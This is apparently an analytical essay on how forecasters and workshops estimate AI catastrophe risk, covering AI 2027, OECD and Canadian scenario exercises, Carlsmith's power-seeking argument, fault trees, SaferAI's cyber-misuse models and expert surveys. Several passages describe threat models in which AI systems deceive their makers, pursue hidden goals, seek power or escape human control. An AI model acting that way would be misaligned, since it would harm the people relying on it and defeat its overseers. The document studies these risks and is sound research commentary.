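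AI 2027 has two endings. The second, in which the company slows down and humans keep control, was written after the first was finished. Lifland says the team wanted to show what success would require, and worried that a single ending would make them look more confident than they were. Both endings branch from the same vote, however, so they vary how the race turns out but not the events that led up to it. Four workshop stories with different starting assumptions would usually cover a wider range of possibilities, though in much less depth.

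### How the early predictions turned out

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the story's first year with what actually happened and estimated that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as predicted.

| Prediction | In the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
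| Leading company's annualized revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months over American rivals |

The 65% depends on how the scores are combined. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of the 15 concern computing power, so the authors preferred to average by category. In mid-2026, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace at 70–90%. It also recorded a clear miss. In the story, the Chinese government has merged the country's AI projects by then, but no such merger seemed to have happened.

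Kokotajlo's and Lifland's date forecasts have moved both earlier and later. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's earlier by a similar amount. The mid-2026 update moved the forecasts slightly earlier again. It also made them conditional on AI advancing as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Some of the forecasters had already been assuming this, although their published notes implied otherwise, so the earlier and later medians are not strictly comparable.

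A good score for 2025 is evidence that AI 2027 is right about the pace of AI progress. It is much weaker evidence for the threat model, because the early predictions are mostly about capabilities, revenue and computing power, and someone who expected a fast but peaceful transition could have made the same ones. The steps that distinguish the takeover story come later. If events look roughly on track, the scoring procedure also estimates how fast they are moving relative to the story and shifts the dates, which changes when the catastrophe happens but not what kind of catastrophe it is. The failed prediction about China and the closer race among American companies are more informative about the threat model, since both bear on why OpenBrain's leaders feel they can't stop.

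### Four futures at the OECD

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, used four short stories to prepare for an October 2024 meeting on AI governance. It based them loosely on a two-by-two matrix, with safety and responsibility on one axis and inclusion and access on the other. Global governance achieves both in the best scenario and neither in the worst. In the other two, it pursues one at the expense of the other.

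Both axes describe what governance prioritizes, so the catastrophes that fit most naturally are failures of governance. Neglecting safety could lead to accidents, misuse or loss of control, and neglecting inclusion could lead to extreme concentrations of wealth and power. The matrix has no quadrant for a world that takes safety seriously but still loses control of AI because the technical problem was too hard. The speed of progress, which drives the plot of *AI 2027*, isn't an axis either. War between AI powers could enter only through a sub-theme on "evolving global power dynamics", which participants discussed under all four scenarios.

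The OECD had other material it could have used. Its expert group on AI futures, whose scenarios were a key input to the meeting according to an OECD summary (2025), had already identified 38 risks. The group was sharply divided over artificial general intelligence, according to the OECD's record of the group's June 2024 meeting. Several members wanted a dedicated programme of scenarios about it, including the risk of people losing control, while others thought the subject already received too much attention. People on both sides can accept axes about governance priorities. Such axes also suit a meeting of governments, which can do more about priorities than about the difficulty of a technical problem.

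### Thirty combinations in Ottawa

The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Canadian government's Privy Council Office brought about 30 officials, researchers and company representatives together for a day in March 2025. Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe the exercise in *AI National Security Scenarios* (2026). They used three factors: how capable AI becomes by 2030 (five states), whether people can control it (two), and whether the leading developers are many, two or one (three). That makes 30 combinations, from which the organisers chose five scenarios before the workshop. (ASI in the table means artificial superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly every cognitive task.)

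| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Controllable? | Who has the best AI | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | barely better than today's | yes | many | misuse |
| Precarious Precipice | advanced, short of general human level | mostly | many | gradual disempowerment |
| Hypercompetition | ASI | yes | two or more | war |
| Hyperpower | ASI | yes | one | global tyranny |
| Rogue ASI | ASI | no | one or more | human extinction |

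This list depends heavily on the factors chosen. Hypercompetition and Hyperpower differ only in the number of developers, but the main danger is war in the first and tyranny in the second. If the organisers had used only capability and control, the two would have been one scenario. The OECD's axes couldn't have separated them either.

The choice among the 30 combinations also mattered. For the less capable systems, the organisers kept only controllable versions, because they thought weaker AI is easier to control and people will adopt controllable AI more widely. As a result, AI that is uncontrollable but not superintelligent has no scenario of its own, although the British government's 2026 set included moderately capable systems that go rogue. The organisers considered human control of superintelligence highly unlikely, but they included two scenarios in which it happens because some companies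 and policymakers are counting on it.

Here too, gradual loss of human influence appears even though no factor measures how many decisions people hand over to AI, but this time it is a main danger. The organisers list the extent of AI adoption among the variables they left out. They already knew the research on gradual disempowerment, which they cite, and added the danger to the scenario it fitted best.

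One part of the workshop comes close to a controlled comparison. Two groups discussed Hyperpower with all three factors in the same states, but one assumed that the United States controlled the only superintelligence and the other that China did. The group with the American version debated the benefits, with some participants suggesting that AI might solve all problems, and listed dangers that included pre-emptive nuclear strikes by rivals, a military coup and extreme concentration of wealth. The group with the Chinese version identified no benefits, and its dangers included a third world war, the annexation of Taiwan, biological weapons and total surveillance. Some of this difference may reflect real differences between the two governments, and some may reflect who was in each group. Participants also described the United States as an ally of Canada. In any case, much of the content came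 from what participants already believed about the two countries rather than from the three factors.

The sets are also less independent than their different formats suggest. Cass-Beggs headed strategic foresight at the OECD before joining CIGI, and the Canadian report cites *AI 2027* and the OECD scenarios as examples of the genre.

### Why detail persuades

Lifland says one reason for writing a story was that it feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument. Psychologists have studied that feeling since the 1970s, and some of their findings raise concerns about risk estimates made after reading scenarios.

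A story is at most as probable as its least probable event. This follows from the conjunction rule, P(A and B) ≤ P(A). Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) how readily people break this rule. Their most famous problem describes Linda, a bright, outspoken woman who was concerned about social justice as a student. When they asked 142 students which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, 85% chose the second.

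Their experiment with forecasters is closer to the case of AI. At a 1982 congress in Istanbul, they asked 115 professional analysts about the following year. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Students estimated the probability of a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people in North America. Their average estimate was 2.2% when the question mentioned no cause and 3.1% when it specified an earthquake in California as the cause. In both cases the extra detail supplied a reason for the outcome, as a storyline does at every step.

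Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. Just before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll (1978) asked people to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than did those who imagined a Ford victory. Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter (1982) found that imagining an event can affect behaviour too. They gave some homeowners in Arizona information about cable television and asked others to imagine themselves enjoying it. When the cable company later offered subscriptions, about 20% of the first group signed up, compared with about 47% of the second.

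The effect can reverse when the event is hard to picture. Steven Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) told students about a fictitious disease said to be spreading on campus. Some read about familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, and others about vague ones, such as a malfunctioning nervous system and an inflamed liver. Compared with students who only read about the disease, those who also imagined it thought they were more likely to catch it if the symptoms were familiar, and less likely if they were vague. If the same holds for AI, stories could widen the gap in how likely different threats seem. Readers can easily picture a machine that deceives its makers, but those who try to imagine a society slowly losing the ability to overrule its software may struggle and end up less worried than before.

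None of these experiments involved reading a long, documented scenario about AI, and the conjunction effect depends partly on how the question is asked. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave a higher figure for the second. When the question was instead how many of 100 men fitted each description, this fell to 25%. A reader of *AI 2027* might make better estimates by asking how many of 100 futures with very fast AI progress would include each step.

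### What a detailed story exposes

The Istanbul result can also be read as support for storytelling. The two averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which one was wrong. The analysts who read about Poland may have overestimated the probability because the story was persuasive, or those who saw only the bare question may have underestimated it because they could think of no way for relations to collapse. The second error is a serious possibility for unfamiliar catastrophes, and describing how one could happen is the obvious way to correct it.

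Writing a storyline can also teach the writers something. *AI 2027* has no good ending for the case where a pause of two or three months is too short to make AI safe. An extended attempt to write one failed because a longer pause needed a degree of international cooperation that the team couldn't make realistic. A list with "racing" and "misalignment" as separate entries would probably not have shown how closely the remedy for one depends on the other.

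A story also gives critics something specific to criticize. In June 2025 a pseudonymous physicist called titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which examined the forecasting code behind the story. It criticized the assumption, used in some of the model's runs, that each doubling in the length of task AI can complete takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, the next takes 3.6, then 3.24, and the infinite series adds up to 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40 months. The model then predicts AI that can handle tasks of any length within 40 months, almost regardless of what AI can do today. Titotal also objected that a graph the AI 2027 team had shared didn't match its own model.

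In July 2025 the forecasters reported changes that made the model's median a year and a half later, and that December they replaced the faulty graph. By mid-2026 they listed "huge weaknesses" in relying on task length, including disagreement over how sharply the trend accelerates. They now also extrapolate company revenue and coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's central guesses are that uplift is 2 today, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that coding is effectively automated at an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If uplift today were only 1.04, which he treats as roughly the lowest credible value, the same calculation would give about 44 months.

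Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, and this made him somewhat more confident. The agreement deserves less weight than he gives it, because he chose the inputs to all three. He says he guessed the parameters without working out the results first, which helps, but the authors acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their existing views.

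In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued that the plot gives the leading AI almost unlimited powers of attack while everybody else's defences hardly improve, although the same technology ought to bring better protection against pandemics and cyberattacks. Lifland's account to Filan partly answers this. The AI in the story is in no hurry, and by the time it strikes, people have handed it the factories, the armed forces and most decisions, so the biological weapon is only one of several ways it could have succeeded. This is a reasonable defence of the ending, but it makes the story depend more on the earlier steps, in which rival governments all come to trust systems with hidden goals.

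Scenario writers often respond to doubts about likelihood by saying that they are not forecasting. Cass-Beggs and da Mota can say this, since they ask readers to set aside what is most likely and consider what would follow if each scenario occurred. *AI 2027* can use this defense less easily because it states that its goal is predictive accuracy. It acknowledges that many of its details are individually unlikely. Lifland, a co-author, recalls giving the particular goals assigned to the AI a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. By the conjunction rule, the "race" ending exactly as written can be no more probable than that. An AI takeover by some other route could still be much more likely, so rejecting the story because of its improbable details is also a mistake.

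## AI catastrophe as a chain of probabilities

An analyst can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe by breaking a storyline into the steps that have to happen and estimating the probability of each. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, did this for the takeover story in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), and later estimates often start from his. His six premises concern AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand how power over people would help those plans, and outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking or military strategy. The premises cover the period up to 2070, and each estimate after the first assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

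| Premise | Estimate | Main reason it might be false |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | AI progress may be too slow |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Specialised systems that don't plan may do the work just as well |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Training and testing may remove most of the problem |
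| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Smaller incidents may already have prompted a response |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | People may still manage to contain it |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | The future that the AI systems create might be a good one |

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%, but the note announcing this gives no new values for the premises, so readers can't tell which ones he changed. He may not have changed any of them much, since raising the two 65% estimates to 75%, the 80% to 92% and the two 40% estimates to 46% gives 10.4%. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the result ran from about 1% to about 40%, and he admitted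 that his central figure moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

These numbers are now mainly of historical interest, because much of the uncertainty in 2021 was about whether anyone would build AI agents at all. Companies now sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so someone might regard the first two premises as settled and set both to 100%. With the other estimates unchanged, the result is about 10%. A chain is easy to update with this sort of evidence, because each new fact bears on a particular step. But even after updating, it gives a probability only for the one threat it describes.

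### Why a long chain can come out too low

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, called the general problem with such arguments the multiple-stage fallacy. Part of the problem is that people are reluctant to give very high probabilities. Someone who never gives any step more than 90% can't give a six-step argument more than 53%, or a ten-step argument more than 35%, however convincing the steps are. An opponent could therefore make almost any conclusion look unlikely by splitting the argument for it into enough steps.

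A more serious error is to treat the steps as independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that advanced AI is hard to control. If it is hard, each of six steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance of happening, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the six together gives 1.6%. The correct probability that all six happen is about 27%, because there is a 50% chance that control is hard, in which case all six happen 53% of the time. The easy case adds almost nothing.

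The usual reply is that properly made conditional estimates avoid this error, and the arithmetic supports it. In the example, once one step has happened, the chance that control is hard rises from 50% to 90%, which makes the second step 82% likely. Once two have happened, the third is 89% likely. Multiplying the six conditional estimates gives the correct 27%. But to make such estimates, people have to imagine having learned that the earlier steps occurred, and then revise everything else they believe. For Carlsmith's fifth premise, that means picturing a world in which AI systems have already done $1 trillion of damage in pursuit of power, and asking what else must be true of the companies and governments in it. Carlsmith plainly tried to do this, since he writes that high-impact failures become a lot more likely once the second and third premises hold, but his numbers don't show whether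 he revised far enough.

As a check, Carlsmith shortened the argument to three premises. He gave a 65% probability that the systems would be feasible, 35% that the problem of unintended power-seeking would be much harder to avoid than to overlook, and 20% that the result would be an existential catastrophe. The product is again about 5%. This match would be good evidence against the fallacy if someone else had supplied the three numbers, but Carlsmith already knew his first answer and says he tried to keep his probabilities consistent. In defence of long chains, he fairly points out that a short argument can hide necessary steps, so a bias in one way of estimating doesn't make another way better.

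Careful conditional estimates don't account for routes to catastrophe outside the chain. A catastrophe can happen even if one of the premises is false, for example because someone builds a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity when there is no strong incentive to. Carlsmith therefore accepts that his 5% is a lower bound even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI, and would add a percentage point or two for the missing routes. The figure also excludes catastrophes that don't involve power-seeking, such as a gradual loss of human influence to systems that never try to gain power, so it isn't an estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe in general.

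### Starting from all the catastrophes

The opposite approach is to start with all AI catastrophes and divide them into categories that don't overlap and leave nothing out. Forecasters who tried this in 2023 calculated the total probability from forecasts on the prediction website Metaculus. Its users gave a 38% chance that the world's population would fall by at least a tenth within some five-year period by 2100, and a 46% chance that AI would be the cause if a global catastrophe occurred. The forecasters multiplied these to get about 17%, then divided by a 65% chance of AGI by 2070 to get roughly 26% for an AI catastrophe if AGI arrives by then.

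They then sorted the catastrophes by four factors, each with two possible states: how intense competition is, how fast AI improves, whether one system or several dominate, and whether those systems share human goals. For each of the 16 combinations, they estimated how often people would have lost control of AI and how often humanity could recover. This gave about a 6% chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe through loss of control and about a 6% chance of any other unrecoverable catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that AI had made more likely. Carlsmith's original chain gives 8%, also assuming that the technology arrives. The two exercises define both the technology and the catastrophe differently, so the similarity means little. The second 6% is more useful because Carlsmith's chain doesn't cover catastrophes without loss of control.

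This approach has its own weakness. The forecasters settled on 26% before they drew up any categories, so a new category could only take probability from the others, whereas the probability of a new route to catastrophe can be added to Carlsmith's estimate. Nobody recorded the reasons behind the 26%, and the people who gave it may have been thinking mainly of rogue AI. Dividing by 65% also assumes that AI catastrophe cannot happen without AGI by 2070, which is hard to reconcile with giving so much weight to wars and pandemics that AI merely makes worse.

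### Fault trees and event trees

Engineers have long used diagrams that combine chains with categories. A fault tree starts with a failure, such as a damaged reactor core, and works backwards to the combinations of causes that could produce it. An event tree starts with an incident, such as a loss of coolant, and works forwards, branching wherever a safety system or an operator may succeed or fail. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the first large-scale use of both was the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Carlsmith's argument is a single path through an event tree, with the other branches left blank.

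A fault tree combines causes mainly through AND gates and OR gates. The event above an AND gate occurs only if every cause below it does, so the analyst multiplies the causes' probabilities, each conditional on the ones before it. The event above an OR gate occurs if at least one cause does. If the causes are independent, its probability is one minus the chance that none of them occurs, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…. Three independent routes to an AI takeover with a 5% chance each would give 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. An analyst who thinks of only two of the routes would get just under 10%.

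Engineers can guard against this by adding a "leak", the probability that the failure happens in a way the tree doesn't show. But someone has to choose that number without knowing what it covers. It is easier to leave the leak out, which amounts to giving unknown routes a probability of zero.

Trees work well for reactors because engineers can list most of the parts and know how each one fails. A general-purpose AI system has no such list, and people use it in settings that its developers never foresaw. Jackson and colleagues see this as the main obstacle to applying the method to AI.

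### Putting a price on AI-assisted cyberattacks

Researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, have tried to adapt these methods to AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the procedure, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to cyberattacks by people using AI.

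The work begins with what is in effect a morphological table, with columns for the attacker, the target and the type of attack. The example in the methodology paper gives 560 combinations. For the cyber models, the researchers kept nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to the theft of secrets by state agencies. They favoured attacks that were already common and removed unrealistic combinations and near-duplicates. They also kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to give attackers noticeable help. This saves experts' time, but a finding that AI increases the risk in most of the nine scenarios is then partly a result of how they were chosen.

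The estimated yearly damage in each scenario is the product of four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. With made-up numbers, 100 gangs that each make 20 attempts, succeed 5% of the time and do $200,000 of damage per success would cost their victims $20 million a year. If AI raised every factor by a fifth, the damage would slightly more than double, because 1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07. The chance of success is itself calculated from a chain of probabilities like Carlsmith's. The attacker has to get into the network, run malicious software and so on, and the experts estimate the chance of each step assuming the previous one succeeded.

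The researchers first estimated these factors for a world without useful AI, mainly from past attacks. No data show how much AI of a given ability would change the factors, so the researchers used tasks from two tests of hacking ability, Cybench and BountyBench, as markers of ability. They asked experts to estimate each factor if an AI system could solve every task up to a certain difficulty. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to take part. Each gave about 50 estimates, discussed them with the others and then revised them.

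All that work covered just one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. For the other eight, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented experts with different backgrounds, and asked one human expert to look for implausible answers. In an earlier check, they had secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a reviewer, and he objected to all three. This gives some reason to trust such reviews, but the check tested only one person, and a reviewer may be much less likely to object to a figure that is only somewhat too low.

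### What the cyber models found

The best AI systems of October 2025 raised the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios, compared with no AI. The estimate for phishing by amateurs rose the most, because AI could already write personalised emails and gather information about the victims. The estimates were higher still under the assumption that AI could solve every task in the two tests. None of the four factors was mainly responsible for the increases across the scenarios, and neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently gained more.

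In the other two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware against large firms, the estimated damage fell. The simulated experts' explanation was that AI tools might mislead attackers or slow them down. But their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the ranges for a world without AI, and this change lowers the average when the original range included a small chance of enormous damage. Part of the fall may therefore have come from the shape of the ranges rather than from any expected effect of AI on attackers.

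Human and simulated experts both worked on the ransomware scenario, which comes close to a fixed-method test because the model, definitions and markers were the same and only the source of the estimates differed. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiplied, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total damage was sometimes more than ten times as large.

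Murray and colleagues recognise that a disagreement of that size on one scenario makes it risky to compare the other eight with it. They ask readers not to base decisions on the exact figures and say that the simulated estimates may be too low throughout. The human estimates weren't obviously right either. One expert, apparently overlooking the starting figure, gave a value with AI that was only a third of the value without it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Publishing numbers at least makes such problems visible, since nobody could have found a tenfold disagreement if both groups had written only that AI "significantly" increases the risk.

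### Threats without an attacker or a date

This procedure requires an attacker, a sequence of steps and a measurable loss. It suits crime, where police reports and insurance claims supply a starting point. It works poorly for attacks that have never happened, because the number of attempts without AI is zero and multiplying it still gives zero. The researchers treat entirely new kinds of attack as beyond their method. They also expect to underestimate total damage where rare, enormous losses make up much of it, since people struggle to account for such losses when estimating an average.

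Murray and colleagues intend the procedure to also cover loss of control, biological weapons and harmful manipulation. They make no such claim for diffuse harms that build up over time, such as labour market disruption. Gradual loss of human influence seems to belong with these harms. It has no attacker and no attempt that succeeds or fails, and each decision to rely on an AI system may be reasonable. An organisation that kept only the threats it could model this way would keep mostly misuse threats, and would leave out gradual loss of influence regardless of the evidence about it.

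Even abrupt loss of control is difficult to break into steps. Cyber researchers can build their chains from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 kinds of step. Jackson and colleagues point out that nothing comparable exists for loss of control, biological weapons or manipulation, so each team has to define its own steps.

Their paper draws on a workshop of 22 experts, who had not agreed on which kind of diagram suits which AI risk. If two groups model the same threat with different diagrams, their results are hard to compare. Most models also treat their inputs as independent, which is rarely justified. For example, an AI system good at writing malware will probably also be good at hiding it. Modelling these connections takes a lot of work, since five inputs have 10 pairs that might be related and ten inputs have 45. Because any set of scenarios covers only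 part of what could go wrong, many current methods in effect give lower bounds on the risk. A lower bound may be enough for choosing between two defences, but it can't establish that a system is safe to release.

The participants increasingly agreed that the field should use several models with different structures and compare them. Two models might give different estimates of the damage but the same result for which precaution would reduce it most, which could be all a decision maker needs. Jackson and colleagues compare this with weather forecasting, where meteorologists combine models and give more weight to those that have predicted better. Meteorologists can do this because they find out every day whether they were right, but there is no record of AI catastrophes with which to weight the models. Several people behind the SaferAI models also helped to write the workshop paper, which makes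 its admissions more credible but means it isn't an outside assessment.

### What happens when a branch is missing

Psychologists have been testing whether the structure of a tree changes people's estimates since the 1970s. In *Fault trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a tree of reasons a car might fail to start and asked them to estimate how many out of 100 failures would belong to each branch. The full tree had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine faults and vandalism, plus one for "all other problems". Other groups saw trees with three of the named branches removed. If they had noticed what was missing, they would have moved its share to "all other problems".

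| Tree | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have had |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 7.8% | n/a |
| Without starting system, ignition and vandalism | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Without battery, fuel system and other engine faults | 22.7% | 61.1% |

The last column is the sum of the shares that people who saw the full tree gave to the missing branches. When those branches were removed, most of their probability went to the branches that were still listed. Experienced mechanics also gave too little to the catch-all branch, so knowing about cars didn't prevent the mistake.

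This is a much better test of a method effect than any of the workshop comparisons. The groups had similar knowledge and answered the same question, and enough people used each version of the tree to show how much answers vary among people given the same one. The difference also mattered in practice, because a garage that stocked spare parts based on the shorter tree would have bought the wrong ones. The result supports the weak claim that the choice of method affects how threats rank, at least for cars.

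How to correct for people's tendency to underestimate causes missing from a fault tree depends on why they do it. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. People may not think of the missing causes. They may stretch the remaining branches to cover them, for example by counting a bad ignition as an engine fault. Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have listed everything important. Trusting a good mechanic's diagram is sensible, but the same trust is dangerous with AI, because the person who drew the tree may know little more than the person reading it. Someone who sees branches for misuse, accidents, rogue AI and "other" will probably give "other" a small share, even if they would have worried about gradual loss of influence had anyone mentioned it.

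When Fischhoff and colleagues described the causes more fully, in the whole tree or in some of its branches, people's perceptions changed only a little. Splitting one branch into two, however, made people think it more important. This suggests that adding a paragraph about rogue AI to a list of AI threats would affect how important people think rogue AI is less than listing it twice, as "deceptive systems" and "systems that resist shutdown".

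### Unpacking and equal shares

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler report the same effect for causes of death in *Support Theory* (1994). They asked students about a randomly chosen death in the United States. On average, students put the probability of a natural cause at 58%. When the question instead listed heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the separate estimates added up to 73%. With a finer division into seven causes, they added up to 127%, although the total can't exceed 100%.

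Their explanation is that people judge descriptions of events more than the events themselves. Each description A has a degree of support, s(A), which depends on the reasons that come to mind, and the judged probability of A as against B is s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B)). If A covers two possibilities, A₁ and A₂, then in this theory s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂), because naming the parts reminds people of reasons that the general label didn't bring to mind. It is therefore hard to say whether the label or the list produces the better answer. About 92% of deaths in the United States at the time had natural causes, so the students who saw three causes were closer to the truth than those who saw one label, while those who saw seven gave far too high a figure.

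Craig Fox and Robert Clemen argue in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005) that people who face a list of possibilities start by giving each an equal share of the probability, then adjust towards what they believe, but not far enough. In five studies, they divided the same set of possibilities in different ways, and the answers moved towards equal shares each time. People who knew more about the subject showed less of this bias, but leading experts in decision analysis, whose job includes designing such questions, still showed some.

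A made-up case shows how this could affect AI estimates. Suppose an expert's private belief, which stays the same throughout, is that loss of control would account for 10% of AI catastrophes. When asked for an estimate, she starts from an equal share for each category and moves three quarters of the way to her own belief. If the choices are "loss of control" and "everything else", she starts from 50% and says 20%. If there are five categories, she starts from 20% and says 12.5%. If the organisers then split loss of control into an abrupt and a gradual kind, making six categories, she starts from a third for the two combined and says about 16%.

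These results and the objection to long chains describe opposite effects. Dividing a catastrophe into steps that must all happen tends to lower its estimated probability, while dividing it into separate ways it could happen tends to raise it. Two analysts with the same beliefs about AI takeover could therefore reach quite different estimates if one listed six premises and the other listed six kinds of takeover. The size of this gap is unknown because none of the AI estimates above came from giving comparable experts different versions of the same tree. SaferAI could test this fairly easily, since it already has a ransomware model and a panel procedure. It could give half of a larger panel a version of the model with two steps merged.

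### Separate writers and underwriters

All of these methods can cover only catastrophes that someone has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the main limit on current analysis of AI risk and proposes a division of labour to address it. One group writes detailed stories of catastrophes that have never happened. Insurance underwriters, working independently, estimate how likely each story is and how much it would cost. Decision makers then combine the results, and the process starts again with new stories.

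Their precedent is terrorism insurance. In 2024 a US government programme gave insurers a scenario in which a car bomb went off at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday morning, and the wind carried radioactive caesium about 10 kilometres across the city. The insurers had to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers. The example shows that companies can put a price on an event with no history. But they did not have to estimate the probability of the bomb, so the example is a precedent for only half of what the underwriters would have to do for AI.

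Carpenter and colleagues model the process mathematically, starting from a standard insurance model in which total losses up to time t are X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t). N(t) is the number of catastrophes so far, which occur at random at some average rate, and each Z is the loss from one of them. If the size of a loss doesn't depend on how often losses occur, the expected loss per year is the rate multiplied by the average loss. For example, an event that happens once in 200 years and costs $400 billion adds $2 billion to the expected annual loss. They sort catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has thought of yet. An analyst who relies on history counts only the first group. Each new story moves a catastrophe from the third group to the second, where an underwriter can estimate it. Under their assumptions, the process gives more complete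 and better calibrated estimates than history alone, but this result is theoretical, and nobody has yet run the process on AI.

One advantage of keeping the two groups apart is that underwriters have no story of their own to defend. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the same team wrote the story and made the forecasts. Carpenter and colleagues also expect independent underwriting to restrain excessive pessimism, because underwriters may assign a very low probability to a frightening story.

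Even with this separation, the underwriters would still read a vivid account before estimating anything, and in the Istanbul experiment a plausible cause was enough to raise forecasters' estimates. The experiments on unpacking also suggest that if the writers produced ten accounts of biological attacks and one of gradual loss of influence, the total for biological attacks would come out too high by comparison. The organisers could check for this by asking some underwriters to estimate the probability of each broad category before they read any stories.

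Gradual loss of influence would still be hard to price. Insurers can price the Atlanta bomb because it goes off at a specific place and time, and the model above counts catastrophes as separate events. The writers would have to choose an event to mark the gradual loss, perhaps the first time a government tries to take a decision back from its AI systems and can't.

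## How question wording changes expert estimates of AI risk

A survey can ask experts directly for the final number, without using chains or trees. The method is then mostly the wording of the question, which is much easier to test than a workshop. If the organisers randomly assign respondents to different versions of a question, the groups should know and believe much the same things on average, so a large difference in their answers comes from the wording.

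The research group AI Impacts built several tests of question wording into a survey in autumn 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues, about 15% of those contacted.

### Every task or every occupation

One group estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and a smaller group estimated the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. These dates seem inconsistent. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, and the second date shouldn't be later than the first.

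Grace and colleagues don't know what accounts for the 69-year gap between the two versions. Only the task version included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People given the occupation version first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking of such a job may well have led them to give a later date. Some may also have pictured employers adopting the machines, although both versions included an instruction to consider only feasibility.

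Unlike the workshop comparisons, this comparison of question wordings has been repeated. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first survey in the series, which 352 researchers answered in 2016. Their combined forecast was that full automation of labour was 122 years away. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast for automating all occupations was more than sixty years later than the forecast for automating all tasks.

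New evidence also moved the answers while the wording stayed the same. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the forecast date moved from 2060 to 2047 for tasks and from 2164 to 2116 for occupations. These shifts of 13 and 48 years are large for a single year, but they are smaller than the gap between the two questions, which was 104 years in 2022 and 69 in 2023. This is consistent with the strong claim, though the evidence is about dates rather than threats.

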